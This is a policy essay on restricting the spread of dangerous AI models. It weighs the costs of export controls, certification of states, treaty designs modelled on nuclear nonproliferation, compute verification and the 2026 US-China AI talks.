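Keeping the model from defenders can easily cause more damage than the control prevents. Suppose foreign misuse of the model would cause 100 units of damage in a year, so the control prevents about 17. In the same 4 months, attacks that don't involve the model cause 200 units of damage abroad. If defenders could have used the model to prevent a tenth of that, the control adds 20 units of damage and leaves people abroad worse off. Exempting hospitals, banks and network defenders would avoid most of this loss, as long as officials can check who they are.

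### Are a few months enough?

Supporters of restrictions can accept a figure like 17% but argue that it leaves out the main benefit of a delay. Four months may be enough to repair the flaws a model can find, and those repairs keep working after the substitute appears. AISI similarly describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

This is a good reply, and it can change the calculation considerably. If repairs during the first 4 months prevent 30% of the misuse in the remaining 8, they add 0.3 × 8/12, or 20 percentage points, to the control's 17%. But this benefit depends on defenders having the model during those months. An order that cuts off foreigners by nationality takes the model away from many of the people who would make the repairs. A staged release that includes vetted foreign defenders makes much better use of the same delay because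 they can help with the repairs.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in repairing it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so a repair that takes weeks to reach people's computers may put them in more danger until it arrives. Browser makers can shorten that delay, but a small hospital that runs old software may not install the update for months, if anyone provides one at all.

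Safeguards can sometimes improve within weeks. Anthropic built and tested a new classifier during the 18 days of the June order. Even if the order had stopped every attack with Fable 5 in that time, it would have prevented only about 5% of a year's misuse, assuming misuse is spread evenly over the year, so most of its safety value must come from the better classifier. A pause does much less for published weights, because users can remove their safeguards.

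A delay of a few months would help less against biological threats, because developing a vaccine, making enough of it and getting it to every country takes longer than sending out a software update. A restriction on a model that could contribute to such threats would have to keep working for much longer than the lags measured in 2026. Those measurements cover general ability and hacking, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models catch up in biology.

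## Could countries agree on common restrictions?

A country that restricts a dangerous AI model on its own loses the sales, while every country the model might have harmed shares the benefit. The restriction may also achieve little, because buyers can turn to a developer in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI. The paper estimates that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China paused.

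Suppose two countries each have a developer that could sell the same hacking model abroad. The sales would bring in 8 units of profit, which the countries would split if both sold. Once either sells, criminals have the model, and a second seller adds no harm. Whether the two countries could agree to restrict sales depends on how much of the harm they would suffer themselves.

| Harm to each home state | Both sell | Only one sells | Neither sells |
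|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 each | −2 for the seller, −10 for the other | 0 |
| 5 | −1 each | 3 for the seller, −5 for the other | 0 |
| 3 | 1 each | 5 for the seller, −3 for the other | 0 |

If the harm is 10, each state prefers not to sell as long as the other doesn't, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. If it is 5, each gains by selling whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither sold, so they need a penalty for selling as well as a way to check. If it is 3, both would rather sell, and the other countries that suffer most of the harm would have to impose the penalty. A state that would lose more than 5 units of other trade by selling would not sell in any of the three cases.

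### Certifying countries

A proposal from 2023 would create such a penalty. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would judge how well each country supervises its developers. It would cover civilian AI only, and it would work like this:

1. A group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards. A few major players would be enough to start, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan.
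2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the state as a whole, not individual companies or models.
4. Certified states refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
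5. They may also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified states.
6. In the strictest version, the organisation certifies a state only if its law contains both of these bans.

Suppose a country lets its developers release models without safety tests, so it has no certificate. A local carmaker that designs its brakes with one of those models could not sell the cars in certified countries. The carmaker would have a reason to lobby its government for stricter supervision of AI. Each country that joined would shrink the carmaker's remaining market and increase this pressure.

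The sixth step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules takes political effort, and each government hopes another will do it. Under the strictest version, a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so punishment would be the default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the same pressure could lead other countries to leave if a large market left.

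The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is good evidence that such pressure changes laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces crime, because nobody can measure money laundering well.

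AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, which has to land at an airport. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a set of brakes, and Trager and colleagues accept that controlling software will require new methods. An import ban also cannot directly stop an agent from breaking into a foreign website. It helps only if it leads the government of the country where the agent runs to supervise the developer.

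The plan would be much weaker without the United States and China, which together control most of the computing power for frontier AI. Other countries could still close their markets to American and Chinese products, but they would have few chips to withhold and would lose access to the best models.

### What poorer countries would give and get

A country with no frontier developer would still have to pass laws, supervise its data centres and turn away uncertified products, which might be the cheapest. Trager and colleagues propose letting the organisation monitor companies for governments that cannot afford their own inspectors, though those governments would still have to impose the penalties. The organisation could also send experts, as the aviation agency did after an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

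In return, the country could keep trading with other members, but it might not get chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for AI exports, so a poor country could meet every standard and the United States could still refuse it a licence. They suggest that the organisation, or a separate one, should help spread safe AI, but leave the details open. This uncertainty is the weakest part of the offer for a country that hopes to build its own AI industry.

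### Restraint in return for access

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons makes a more explicit offer. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

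This bargain depends on separating peaceful uses from military ones. Inspectors can measure the fuel in a reactor and notice if some is missing. It is much harder to give a hospital the weights of a model that can find software flaws but not exploit them. An AI treaty could offer remote access instead, but the supplier could cut off that access.

Exporters can also change the terms. India never joined the treaty, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, exempted it from the usual conditions and allowed civilian nuclear trade. Countries that had given up the weapons option could fairly ask what they had gained by doing so.

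Several draft AI treaties borrow from the nuclear treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In "Weapons of Mass Disruption" (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would promote beneficial uses and coordinate governments' enforcement of a few global "red lines", such as one against AI that people cannot control.

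The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is much looser. Its 42 members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses, and each then decides for itself which exports to license. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, although for sensitive items it has to tell the others. Some other export control groups prevent this with a "no undercut" rule. Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists, and China is not a member. The lists generally exempt technology in the public domain, so they would do little to restrict published model weights unless members changed that rule.

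MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest of these designs. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, whereas Trager and colleagues would only require a licence at that level. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, so training a similar model in the same way would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

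| Arrangement | What may cross a border | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | AI products from certified states; chips and models to certified states, if the exporter agrees | The organisation certifies; each exporting state may still refuse |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology under inspection, but no weapons | Exporting states, relying on IAEA inspections |
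| Wassenaar Arrangement | Whatever each member licenses from the common lists | Each member |
| Chesterman's agency | AI for beneficial uses within the red lines | Member states, coordinated by the agency |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI chips to members that accept monitoring, but not to countries outside the treaty | A council that initially consists of the United States and China |

### Could anyone check?

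Verification is easiest for chips. They are expensive, only a few companies make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Scher and colleagues propose using supply records, electricity consumption, intelligence and inspections to find existing chips, then monitoring what the owners do with them. They reject voluntary declarations because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

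Better methods weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, what once took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² after a little over four years, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. The ban might be enforceable, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but governments would have to interview and watch scientists who had done nothing wrong.

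Chip monitoring does not reveal who has copied a model. A state could obey every limit on training and still secretly pass existing weights to an ally. Certification could also miss such a transfer, because it mostly checks whether a government has good rules and competent inspectors.

Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect the leading companies and that the international organisation audit the regulators. This gives up some verification to protect secrets, since international inspectors might learn how to build the same models, and the inspectors' home governments might want them to. The United States and China would be more likely to join under this arrangement, but other countries would have to trust American and Chinese officials to report on companies that Washington and Beijing want to succeed. A country with enough expertise could run its own checks, as American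 aviation officials do, but most countries could not.

### A cartel of rich states?

Poorer countries may suspect that the leading AI powers would use common restrictions to stay ahead. They have good reason to under MIRI's draft, because the United States and China would run the council and could admit others when they saw fit. Scher and colleagues answer that these two countries' participation matters most and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Those arguments support giving the two a veto, but they don't justify denying a vote to countries that could be hurt just as badly.

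The certification plan reserves a place on the organisation's board for countries without frontier developers, but it might also give the leading AI countries extra influence. The IAEA, for example, guarantees seats to the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues argue that powerful states might stay out without this influence. They also suggest that a leading state could protect its secrets by recommending a standard without giving the technical reasons, and that the organisation might adopt it. Brazil could then lose trade for not following a rule that was never explained to it.

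Companies also have an interest in the standards, since strict rules could keep out smaller competitors. The organisation would need their advice because they know most about frontier models. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked for Microsoft, although it does not necessarily represent their employers' views. The proposal's main safeguards are a permanent staff independent of the members and a board that includes civil society. It cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal votes. Equal votes would stop companies from outvoting everyone else, but the other groups would need their own experts to know when a proposed test was too weak.

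### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Chinese foreign ministry said the next round of talks was scheduled for November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

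Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had discussed AI and that both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But by 22 November there were apparently no public reports of a separate session of the Dialogue or of a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place, unless the leaders' conversation counts.

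A US-China channel for sharing warnings would be much easier to accept than a restriction, because neither country would have to keep a model within its borders and companies would lose no sales. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it was not an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do this now.

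The US and China have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two experts on the question. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, and a channel between the US and China would not warn Australia in either case.

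According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on one restriction in Shenzhen, that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This limits how each government uses AI, but not what it lets its companies export. The article mentions no way to check compliance.

The United Nations has a process for discussing AI but not for restricting it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can control what states export. China wants the UN to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important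 pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include an incident channel. But on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. For now, the two governments are prepared to warn each other about accidents, while each restricts exports on its own terms. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable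 future".
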